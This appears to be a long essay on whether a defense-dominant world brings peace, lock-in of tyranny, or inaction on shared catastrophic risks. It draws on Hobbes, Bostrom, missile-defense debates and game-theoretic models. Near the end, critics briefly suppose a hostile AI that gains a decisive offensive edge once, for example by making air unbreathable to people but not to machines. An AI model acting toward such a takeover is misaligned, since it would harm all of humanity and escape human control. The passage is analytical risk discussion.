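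Suppose three of ten countries are tyrannies, and conquest turns free countries into tyrannies exactly as often as the reverse. Ending conquest would spare everyone the wars and leave the average number of tyrannies at three, but the same three peoples would live under tyranny forever, instead of different peoples at different times. Someone who cares only about total suffering should welcome the change, while someone who thinks it especially bad for the same people to suffer without end has a reason to hesitate. Ending conquest would do more harm if free countries usually won wars, for example because they were richer, and would be a gain if tyrannies usually won.

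Lock-in could also happen without strong defenses. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, and he thinks it would then probably try to make its position permanent. If attack were easy, it could gain permanent control of the whole world. In his earlier book, which Hanson quotes, he wrote that conquest "may well be the most likely" way for a single value system to become dominant. Hanson thinks values will converge much sooner if central powers can restrict competition, even if they do so to give humanity time to reflect.

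The defenses that protect a tyrant also protect free societies from him and from anyone else who wants to rule everybody. Someone who fears lock-in has to compare a defense-dominant world, where some people may never escape a bad ruler, with a world where a bad ruler may gain permanent control of everybody.

### Ideas, trade and emigration

Free societies that survive may also change their neighbors without invading them, as Caplan thinks they did in the twentieth century. Writing on Econlib (2005), he argues that totalitarian regimes are weakest when power passes to new leaders. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. A totalitarian state needs successors who still believe in the system, but it cannot shield them from discouraging news of the outside world without falling dangerously behind its rivals.

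Secure borders weaken this process. A tyranny that does not fear invasion can fall behind in wealth and science as long as its defenses work, so it can keep its future leaders ignorant, and a ruler who never died would not need successors. Free neighbors would still set an example, but the tyranny would have less reason to let anyone see it.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked whether rival immortal powers would keep competing, so that something like natural selection would keep changing which values prevail. If defense were dominant, these powers could not destroy one another. They could still compete for migrants, customers and admirers, but only where people are free to choose.

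Outsiders might also buy better treatment for an enclave's victims. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares such deals to the purchases of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can get most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because few other people care about them as much. Similarly, a minority that cares about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well. This might be cheap if the mistreatment is only a side effect of, say, saving on computing costs, but a ruler who enjoyed cruelty would ask for much more.

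Trade also makes extortion possible. In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. A ruler who learned that foreigners would pay him to stop hurting digital minds would have a reason to create more of them and threaten to hurt those too, and nobody could invade to stop him. The essay warns that on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. It also expresses doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

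People can emigrate without making a deal with their ruler, as long as he lets them go and another country takes them in. Emigration may also help those who stay, because a ruler who needs workers must then treat them well enough to keep them.

### If the ruler also controls information and exit

A ruler who decides what his subjects can read and whether they may leave ends emigration and most persuasion. MacAskill suggests developing communication tools that would work under advanced AI surveillance and censorship, and these might reach some people. But they would have to get past a government that controls the networks and probably has far more computing power than its subjects. They would not help minds that run on hardware the ruler owns or whose opinions he designed. Outsiders could still try to persuade the ruler, but as MacAskill points out, a dictator never has to listen to an opposing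 view.

Outsiders could still trade with the ruler, who may want things from abroad and agree to treat his subjects better in return. But such trade would be weaker, because outsiders could not tell whether he had kept his word unless he let them inspect, and he could still extort them by threatening his victims.

The other two replies still hold, because they do not depend on what the ruler allows. Conquest would not reliably have put someone better in his place, and strong defenses elsewhere would stop him from ruling the rest of the world. These are good reasons to prefer a defense-dominant world to one that a single tyrant could take over, but they do not help the people already inside the enclave. Those people might have to hope that Hanson is right about institutions that never die, and that the ruler's system will eventually change in ways he did not plan.

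## The case that it blocks action on shared dangers

A shared catastrophic risk, such as an engineered disease, is a danger that one actor can create and that harms everyone, including those with good defenses. Governments usually need common rules to control such a danger at its source. According to an old argument in political philosophy, people accept common rules because they fear one another. If so, states that feel safe may never agree to the rules they need.

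### Fear as the reason for government

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) starts from the fact that even the strongest man can be killed by weaker men, who can act in secret or join forces. Each person's safest course is therefore to master others before they master him. Even people who would happily keep to what they have must do this, because they could not survive for long "by standing only on their defence". People escape this danger when each gives up the right to do as they like, provided that others do the same, and accepts a power that can keep them all in awe.

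This argument assumes that defense is weak, and Hobbes saw that it applied less to states. He compared kings to gladiators because they keep forts and guns along their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. But he thought this also protected their subjects' work, which made life under them less miserable than life without government. He did not conclude that kings need a ruler of their own.

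In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, Immanuel Kant (1784) expected war, exhaustion and the cost of staying armed in peacetime to eventually drive states into a league, in which even the smallest state could rely on the united power of all the others. Strong defenses would relieve much of this pressure, which would be a great benefit. Kant wrote that states could have used reason to see that they should form a league, without all the suffering, but states that don't listen to reason would have less pressure to form one.

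In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2007) argues that people who can severely hurt one another cannot be secure without some authority over them, and that technology has steadily enlarged the area across which people can do such harm. He concludes that security now requires a world government, though one whose parts restrain each other, because a government can be as dangerous to its people as having none. He also says in an interview, *Theory Talk #60*, that the restraints people need depend on their material circumstances.

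If new defenses made it hard for people to hurt each other at all, Deudney's reason for a world government would largely disappear. But defenses that only prevent conquest can strengthen it. Nuclear weapons, for example, protect a great power's territory but also make it much easier to kill its people, which on Deudney's theory makes common government more necessary. Nuclear states may therefore need common rules more than before, but see less need for them because their territory is secure.

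Suppose ten states face a disaster that would cost each of them $1 trillion. A treaty would cut the chance of it by five percentage points, but only if all ten sign, and each must spend $30 billion on inspections. The treaty saves each state an expected $50 billion, so all of them should sign. Then one state builds defenses that would reduce its own loss to $200 billion. The treaty now saves that state only an expected $10 billion, so it refuses to sign, and the other nine lose their protection. They could pay it the $20 billion it would lose by signing, but it can demand far more if it knows the treaty is worth a combined $180 billion to them after costs.

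If all ten states had the same defenses, the disaster would do only a fifth of the damage and the treaty would matter much less. The problem arises when some states are safer than others, or when states are less safe than they believe.

### Which dangers better defense removes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than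 half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom thinks three features of the present world leave it exposed. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things in secret. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks being confident that it is false would be unreasonable.

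He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Bostrom's example | What could prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1:** individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | An atomic bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| **Type 2a:** powerful actors have strong reasons to do something hugely destructive | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
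| **Type 2b:** a great many people have reasons to do something slightly harmful | Global warming several times worse than the real problem | Global governance, usually without close surveillance |
| **Type 0:** a technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone is cautious |

Bostrom accepts that defense can sometimes end a vulnerability, by making it affordable to stop the technology from doing unacceptable damage. How much defense can do depends on the type of vulnerability.

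**Easy mass destruction.** A secure border cannot stop a bomber who already lives in the city. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be willing to use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Defenses against the weapon itself would help, but they would have to be very good. He estimates halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because a future weapon might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to a billion. Halving the deaths in each attack would reduce the risk by the same small amount, since it would only double the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization.

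Defenses against disease could do much better than this, because they can stop an outbreak from growing. In Buterin's scenario, filtered air and pocket testers end an epidemic in two months. There may be no equivalent for nuclear explosions. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay, makes a similar objection to d/acc as a whole. Defenders must prepare for every weapon, while an attacker can choose one that has no good defense, or release two epidemics at once. If even one such weapon is cheap, spreading powerful AI widely helps attackers more than defenders.

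A commenter on the essay disagrees. He thinks ordinary people gained political power because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so he welcomes cheap weapons that can hurt the powerful, which is a serious point about tyranny. He also doubts that a terrorist cell could ever defeat an army, but someone who releases a disease could kill a billion people without defeating one.

**Safe first strikes.** The case for defense is strongest here, because a world where striking first is safe is nearly the opposite of a defense-dominant one. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and missiles were easier to destroy. Each side might then have attacked out of fear that the other was about to. Protecting the ability to retaliate removes this danger, but some ways of protecting it are better than others. A country that builds enough hardened missile silos to be sure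 of retaliating may also have enough missiles to threaten a first strike of its own.

This type also includes risks that governments knowingly take in a race. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of destroying all life, and scientists had needed ten more years to be certain. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A country confident of surviving a German bomb would have had less reason to hurry, but no defense would have saved anyone if the atmosphere had ignited.

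**Harm from many small acts.** Better defense helps least here because nobody is attacking. Bostrom imagines a practice that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world adopts it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt that many people. A rich country might build sea walls against rising water, but it would then have less reason to cut its own emissions. Governments would need to agree on what to forbid, but they would not need to watch everyone, because dangerous emissions take time to build up and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

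**Hidden dangers.** In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to produce 6 megatons. It produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. A similar mistake about the atmosphere could have ended life on Earth. People cannot build specific defenses against a danger they do not know about, though shelters and stored food might help some survive. World government might not help either, since Bostrom has in mind cases where even well-coordinated governments would go ahead. Blaming defense dominance for this type of disaster would therefore be unfair, except that a world with many independent developers may make more such mistakes.

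### When some states will not help

In several of these cases, one uncooperative state could endanger everyone. Bostrom gives the example of a biological technology so dangerous that a single malicious user could kill billions. Every country would have to watch its citizens closely enough to prevent this. A country might refuse for respectable reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy, but other countries would still see it much as they see a failed state that shelters pirates.

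In a defense-dominant world, other countries could not force a well-defended country to comply with measures against a shared danger, or to stop building a dangerous AI system. Bostrom notes that catastrophe could be prevented if one superpower became dominant enough to impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. Strong defenses rule this out, and many people want them for that reason. Bostrom also warns that a world government driven by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. He does not say whether protection from catastrophe would be worth that risk.

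States may also agree that a danger exists and still leave others to deal with it. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), the political scientists Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder compared European alliances before the two world wars. Before 1914, governments overestimated the advantage of attacking, so they feared that an ally's defeat would soon lead to their own. They committed themselves so firmly to their allies that a quarrel in the Balkans drew in nearly all of them. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union believed that defense had the advantage and expected Germany to be slow to defeat anyone, so each tried to leave the work of stopping it to the others, which political scientists call buck-passing.

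Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 and invaded the Soviet Union a year later. But this disaster happened because these governments were wrong about the balance between offense and defense. If defense had been as strong as they thought, France would probably have held out, and leaving the work to others would have done much less harm. The years before 1914 also suggest that fear does not reliably produce the right kind of cooperation.

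The 1930s are a more worrying precedent for shared dangers than for invasions. A government could be right that no army can cross its border, and for that reason do little about a disease or a risky experiment abroad. In a conventional war, its defenses might make up for its inaction, but they would not protect it from these dangers.

### A million independent settlements

The more independent actors there are, the more likely one of them is to cause a catastrophe. Jordan Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026) applies this to a civilization spread across many star systems.

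Stone is concerned with disasters that could destroy even a civilization the size of a galaxy. One is vacuum decay, in which empty space changes into a more stable state. Physicists have not ruled this out. If it is possible, an experiment using at least the energy of a star might start the change in one place. The change would then spread at the speed of light, altering the laws of physics wherever it went, and no warning could arrive before it.

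Settling other worlds protects a civilization from local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but it increases the risk from something like vacuum decay. Stone quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a civilization with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century.

A smaller example shows how quickly the risk adds up. Suppose there are a million independent settlements, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting a catastrophe that no defense can stop. The chance that at least one does so is

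1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 percent per century. The chance that all of them avoid it for ten centuries is about one in 22,000. To get the combined risk below 1 percent per century, each settlement would have to reduce its own risk to less than about one in 100 million.

Stone thinks physics favors defenders in space, although he is unsure by how much. If he is right, the settlements could remain independent for a very long time, because none could conquer the rest. A careful majority would then be unable to stop a careless minority, however much the majority had to lose. Stone considers possible solutions, such as limits on the resources any one settlement can own, but someone would have to enforce them.

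The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration, since nobody knows the real risk, which may be zero. Stone's estimate of the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent. That uncertainty makes a large difference to the risk over long periods. If there is a 50 percent chance that such a catastrophe is possible at all, the risk is about 32 percent in the first century and can never rise above 50 percent, because every settlement lives under the same physical laws.

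A commenter on the earlier post thinks that most of the proposed disasters either depend on doubtful physics or are ones people could defend against. Stone partly agrees, writing that self-replicating hostile spacecraft might be easy to repel unless they first had time to multiply in empty systems. The argument then rests mainly on the few dangers that permit no defense, which are also the most speculative.

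### Why safe states might still cooperate

Good defenses leave governments with fewer problems to solve together. If cities can stop epidemics by filtering their air, their governments don't need a worldwide agreement on every laboratory technique that might start one. Defenses also give governments more time to reach the agreements they do need. Bostrom points out that countries may need decades to negotiate and set up an agreement, while a new danger might leave them only days, so he recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones, or as soon afterwards as possible. But he does not think this is enough where destruction has a permanent advantage. Governments would still have to agree about those cases, although a treaty on one or two technologies should be easier to negotiate than a world government.

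When conquest is hard, a government can also reduce its forces or let in foreign inspectors for the sake of an agreement without risking its survival. The Cold War provides some evidence for this, since nuclear weapons made both superpowers very hard to conquer. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each let the other's inspectors visit its bases and stay at one of its missile plants. The two countries had also worked together to eradicate smallpox, a disease neither could fully protect itself from while it survived elsewhere.

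In the same year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The damage was a clear case of harm from many small acts. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, though nobody could have conquered the United States or the Soviet Union to make them take part. The agreement restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a non-military reason to sign.

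These examples suggest that states don't have to be frightened to accept common rules. But manufacturers could replace most of the ozone-destroying chemicals at modest cost, and both superpowers kept their ability to retaliate when they gave up intermediate-range missiles. Bostrom observes that the world has made only limited progress on nuclear disarmament, even though everyone accepted that the danger was real and the weapons have cost more than ten trillion dollars. A state that is able to accept an agreement may still not want one, especially if it has to give up what makes it feel safe.

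Finally, independent societies may come to want the same things. Stone considers this one of the strongest reasons not to worry about a vulnerable universe. If there are moral truths that advanced civilizations tend to discover, or if they all rely on similar AI systems, they may behave similarly without anyone forcing them to. They would only need to agree not to do things that might destroy everyone else.

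Nearly all of them would have to agree, though. Suppose 999,900 of the million settlements become perfectly safe, and the remaining 100 each have a 1 percent chance per century of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given century is still about 63 percent. Good values also do not prevent honest mistakes like the one at Castle Bravo. And if the settlements agree only because they all run copies of the same AI, their risks are no longer independent. As Stone notes, the chance of a catastrophe would then be close to either zero or one, depending on what that AI decides to do.

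## The case that there is no single balance to tilt

Some critics doubt that a defense-dominant world is possible, though people who hope for one and people who fear one usually agree that it is. The cost ratio compares one attacker with one defender over one objective, so it can favor defense in one conflict and offense in another. An invention that strengthens defense in one place may therefore make attack easier somewhere else.

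### Two rivals and two ratios

Critics of defensive acceleration use two imaginary countries to illustrate how the balance between offense and defense can depend on the attacker's goal. Lowland lies on open plains, and its rival Highland lies in the mountains. To seize half of Highland, Lowland would have to spend three times what Highland spends to stop it. But if Highland has too few people to guard all its land, Lowland could take the whole country by just matching Highland's spending. If Highland improves the defenses of only half its land, Lowland may decide to try to take the whole country instead.

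The ratio also depends on who attacks. Plains are hard to defend, and Highland has built its army for attack, so each dollar it spends on invading half of Lowland forces Lowland to spend six on defense. That is a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives what critics call the compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below one means that both countries get more for their money by attacking. Lowland must spend $3 on offense to match each dollar of Highland's defense, but $6 on defense to match each dollar of Highland's offense. Highland has the advantage either way, but each dollar it spends offsets twice as much of Lowland's spending when it attacks. Anyone who looked only at how hard Highland is to invade would miss that attacking is the better use of money for both countries.

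Lowland then builds walls that raise the cost ratio for invading it from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance rises to 3:1, and at this point both countries do better by defending, as supporters of defensive technology promise.

But a third country, Coastland, has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious disease. It has never used the disease against Lowland, because infected people would bring it back across the border and Coastland cannot afford to protect its own population. Lowland's walls now keep Lowland's sick people in, so Coastland can attack at much less risk to itself. If the compound balance between these two countries is now 1:50, the geometric mean of the two balances is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1:4, which favors offense. Their ordinary average is about 1.5:1, which favors defense. There is no agreed way to combine them, and any average may be misleading when one of the conflicts could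 kill far more people than the other.

The walls are the least believable part of the story, since no border wall is likely to contain an epidemic. A vaccine would be more realistic. A government that had secretly vaccinated its own people could release a disease abroad with less fear of its return. Similarly, in conventional war, a temporary advantage in electronic warfare can disable air defenses and allow a much more destructive air attack (NDU Press, 2021).

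### When a shield helps the attacker

Missile defense is the most important real case. Jervis observed that a shield over cities can be an offensive weapon. In a simple example, two rivals have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds a shield that can shoot down 90. If the other side attacks first with everything it has, 910 warheads get through and the shield is nearly useless. If the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, the rival can fire back only 100, and the shield stops 90 of them. The shield works best for a country that starts the war, so its rival has a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire them before it loses them.

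In *Missile Defense Reimagined*, Deaile finds versions of this worry in two Cold War strategists, Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling. Brodie preferred hardened missile silos and dispersed bombers, which cost less than interceptors and protected the ability to retaliate. Schelling distrusted even civil defense, since a country that expected its people to survive retaliation might be more willing to start a war. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, disagreed with both. He thought a country's threats were more believable if it could survive carrying them out, so defenses would deter enemies and reassure allies.

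The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet missile defenses. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, each country could defend its capital and one missile field, and the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not grow into a national shield. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) explains that limiting defenses would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. American officials had also concluded that a shield against a large Soviet attack would not work. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025).

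The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and what followed gives some support to both sides. The United States and Russia agreed that same year to cut their nuclear forces further. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin announced new nuclear weapons to counter American missile defenses, including the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can supposedly fly long detours to avoid radar. Russia claimed a successful test of it in 2025.

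Safety from nuclear war can also encourage smaller wars. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. If neither of two nuclear powers dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a limited one, because it expects the other not to escalate. A common example is the Kargil war of 1999, which began when Pakistan sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Scholars disagree about the example, since Pakistan may instead have hoped that the danger of escalation would bring in other governments. If the paradox is real, countries that nobody can conquer may still fight over islands and border posts, or through proxies.

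Bermant (2026), in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, argues that Israel's defenses have both prevented and encouraged fighting. In 2012 they stopped enough rockets from Gaza that Israel did not need to launch a ground offensive. In April 2024 Israel and its partners intercepted 99 percent of about 320 Iranian missiles and drones, and President Biden urged Israel to "take the win". But Bermant argues that confidence in these defenses helped persuade Israel to bomb Iran's nuclear and missile programs in June 2025, because its leaders expected to withstand the retaliation. Israel stopped 86 percent of the missiles in that war, but the rest killed at least 33 people, and Israel used up much of its stock of interceptors. Israel had other reasons to attack, including the weakness of Iran's air defenses, so it is hard to say how much confidence in its own defenses mattered.

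### The dispute over Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States, now called Golden Dome, that would stop attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. The plan has since become more modest. The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the first stage would use existing systems to defend against "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that this stage is due by 2028 and a second, with newer technology, by 2035.

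Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching the original order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Even that system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. The Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* reports that the 7,800 satellites in the CBO's model could deal with up to ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time.

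*The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that a missile shield can do harm even if it doesn't work. Rival governments plan for what it might become, so a huge budget and an ambitious goal are enough to make them build more weapons. Russia can do this quickly by putting more warheads on its existing missiles, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026. Lamb and Grego also fear that weapons meant to hit missiles just after launch would make crises faster, more automated and therefore more prone to mistakes.

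Tom Karako, a missile defense specialist, took the opposite view in *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025), a discussion at CSIS, a Washington research institute. He thought the shield would be stabilizing and asked whether anyone would tell Ukraine that missile defense is dangerous. He also pointed out that Russia and China have extensive defenses of their own. He predicted that Golden Dome would be limited, since a shield against everything is impossible, and Guetlein's first stage fits that prediction. Heather Williams, a nuclear specialist at the same event, said she could not judge the program without knowing what it was, but noted that Russia and China had been building up their forces for at least a decade and that China's arsenal was growing by 20 percent a year.

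So Golden Dome cannot have started the Russian and Chinese buildups. American defenses may still have contributed to them, because the United States had been building a smaller missile shield since it left the ABM Treaty.

### How many interceptors would it take?

The most disputed part of Golden Dome is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated how large such a fleet must be. Satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment, and the rest are out of reach. The number needed is roughly

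N = M × 4R² sin L / (v(b − d) + r)²

where M is the number of missiles launched together, R is the Earth's radius and L is the highest latitude that the fleet must cover. The missiles burn for b seconds, the defender needs d seconds to detect them and release an interceptor, and the interceptor flies at speed v. The last term, r, is the radius of the area from which the missiles come.

In one scenario, North Korea launches four missiles that burn for 100 seconds. A defender who needs 30 seconds to react has 70 seconds left, enough for an interceptor flying at 4 kilometers per second to travel 280 kilometers. At any moment only about one satellite in 1,400 is within that range, so keeping four there takes more than 5,600 satellites. Lair and colleagues chose such a fast-burning missile to show how much burn time matters, and North Korea may not be able to build one yet.

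The table gives their results for interceptors of this speed and a 30-second reaction time.

| Missiles to stop | Interceptors | Initial cost | Yearly upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mobile North Korean missiles, 100-second burn | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 missiles in China's densest silo field, 190-second burn | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles, 245-second burn | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

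By comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest existing satellite fleet, has about 10,500 satellites. The Russian case looks cheap because it allows interceptors another 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time most warheads may have separated and escaped. All three fleets provide only one interceptor per missile, with no allowance for misses. The cost estimates also assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million, which Lair and colleagues consider unrealistically low. Upkeep is high because about a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail every year.

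An attacker can make interception much harder with a modest change to its missiles. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. If China's missiles burned out that quickly, the defender would need about 130,000 interceptors by the formula, instead of 27,000. The defender could react faster, but a 15-second reaction time would leave nobody time to make a decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

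The satellites also need defending. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small weapons launched from the ground could destroy undefended interceptor satellites at a fortieth of the satellites' cost. Russian and Chinese anti-satellite weapons probably cost much more than the study assumed. Still, a satellite that defends a city against missiles may be an easy target for another weapon. Lair and colleagues think that faster missiles would do little harm to stability, but that nuclear weapons in orbit and attacks on satellites would harm it greatly.

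### Software and disease

AI may help defenders in some fields and attackers in others, or help each at different times. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considered the arguments about computer security and found no single answer. AI can take over tasks that overwhelm defenders and replace people who make mistakes. But it also makes computer systems larger and more complex, and AI components are often vulnerable. Some systems may give one AI so much information or control that it becomes a very valuable target. CSET thinks defenders could gain more than attackers because they can slow intruders down, but only if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

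*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how the same technology could favor first one side and then the other. In its models of invasions and cyberattacks, when both sides invest more, offense benefits while spending is low and defense benefits once spending is high enough. For example, a small army defending a long border leaves gaps that a large enough army can fill.

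A simplified example shows how this might work for software. A program has ten hidden flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that the defenders have not found and fixed. Their chance of success is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

If p is 1 percent, the attackers succeed about 9 percent of the time, because they hardly ever find anything. If better tools raise p to 50 percent, they succeed 94 percent of the time. If p reaches 99 percent, their chance falls back to 9 percent, because the defenders have already fixed nearly everything. A large software company might reach 99 percent years before a small hospital that is slow to install updates. The balance would then differ between the company and the hospital, even though attackers and defenders had the same AI in both cases.

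Scientists have already used an AI model to design genomes for new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, as Wiblin describes in an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange. Many of the viruses worked when the scientists built them in a laboratory, and some outperformed natural viruses of the same family. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and doctors can use some of them to treat infections. But Moulange warns that people may also be able to engineer things worse than anything nature has produced.

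Better defenses may also arrive too late. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, an online essay, rejects the argument that people should speed up AI to prevent extinction from disease. The air filters in Buterin's scenario and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps can be installed before advanced AI arrives and before anyone identifies the disease. But they would do little against a disease that spreads through food or mosquitoes, so biology has no single balance either.

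### Does the balance ever change much?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, thinks people on all sides expect too much from new technology. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the world nor disappeared. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no visible increase in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, even though armies went from swords to nuclear weapons.

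One of his explanations is that attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that helps with only one of these tasks may change little. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* adds that people switch to alternatives. If oil doubles from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can substitute $150 of vegetable oil will do so, and its costs will rise by only half. Similarly, a president who faces better rifles can stop walking through crowds.

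Critics reply that deaths in war do not measure the balance between offense and defense. Easy conquest should cause more wars, but strong defenses can make each war longer, as in the First World War. Ten short wars that kill 100,000 people each have the same total death toll as one long war that kills a million, though the first pattern suggests easy attack and the second strong defense. Changes in territory might be a better measure. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and no four groups could have controlled that much 100,000 years ago. In the long run, then, conquest has often succeeded.

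A stable average also doesn't protect people from being conquered during a brief period when attack is easy. Some critics worry that a hostile AI system might need the advantage only once, and that it might not have to protect itself from its own weapons. For instance, if it could make the air unbreathable, people would need sealed buildings to survive, but machines would not.

Some critics add that the worst wars have become deadlier over the centuries, but this is less certain because there have been too few very large wars to establish a trend. Tabarrok's evidence is a good reason to doubt that every new technology will upset the balance. But his computer security figures stop in 2020, before AI systems could do much hacking on their own.

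### What a rough tendency can still do

Supporters of the standard view can accept most of this. Lynn-Jones describes offense-defense theory as a collection of hypotheses about the balance's effects, not strictly a theory. Those hypotheses do not require every conflict to have the same ratio. Machine guns and trenches made attack harder along many borders at once, and a vaccine available everywhere would protect people against both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. Economists likewise find it useful to know that prices are rising overall, even when the price of bread is falling.

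A rough tendency is most useful where it is clear who the attacker is. Installing air filters in a city is unlikely to help a lone terrorist attack it. But either of two rival governments might attack, and a defense that only one of them has may protect it from retaliation. Even the critics who devised the example of Lowland and Highland favor some defensive technologies, especially against biological attack. They want governments to check how each technology would affect other conflicts a country might face, and to keep working on alliances.

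## Does strong defense bring peace or long stalemates?

Strong defenses give governments less reason to start a war, but they can also make a war very hard to win. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe built a mathematical model that includes both effects and the cost of staying armed in peacetime. In their model, as in the standard view, states do best when defense is very strong. But they do worst when neither attackers nor defenders have much of an advantage, and strong offense falls in between. The ranking is the same in the first version of the paper, posted in 2021, and the 2024 version.

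### What peace and war are worth

The model has two identical states, each with resources worth 1 in every period. Each spends a share, a, on arms and consumes the rest. The states also divide something they both want, such as a disputed province, which is worth W in total. Each gets half of it as long as they are at peace. A payoff in the next period is worth only d times as much as the same payoff now, so lasting peace is worth

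(1 − a + W/2) / (1 − d).

A state that attacks is making a bet. If it loses, it gets nothing from then on. If it wins, it gets all of W and the loser's territory, which it values at l. It must bear the cost of the war, c, which the model spreads over all later periods, but it never needs to buy arms again because it has no rival left. If p is the attacker's chance of winning, attacking is worth

1 − a + pF / (1 − d), where F = W − c + d(1 + l).

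Suppose W = 0.4, c = 0.2, l = 0.5 and d = 0.9, which makes F equal to 1.55. If each state spends 10 percent of its resources on arms, peace is worth 11 to each and an attack is worth 0.9 + 15.5p. Peace then holds as long as p, the attacker's chance of winning, is below about 65 percent. If each state spends 30 percent on arms, peace is worth only 9, and attacking becomes worthwhile when the chance of winning reaches about 54 percent.

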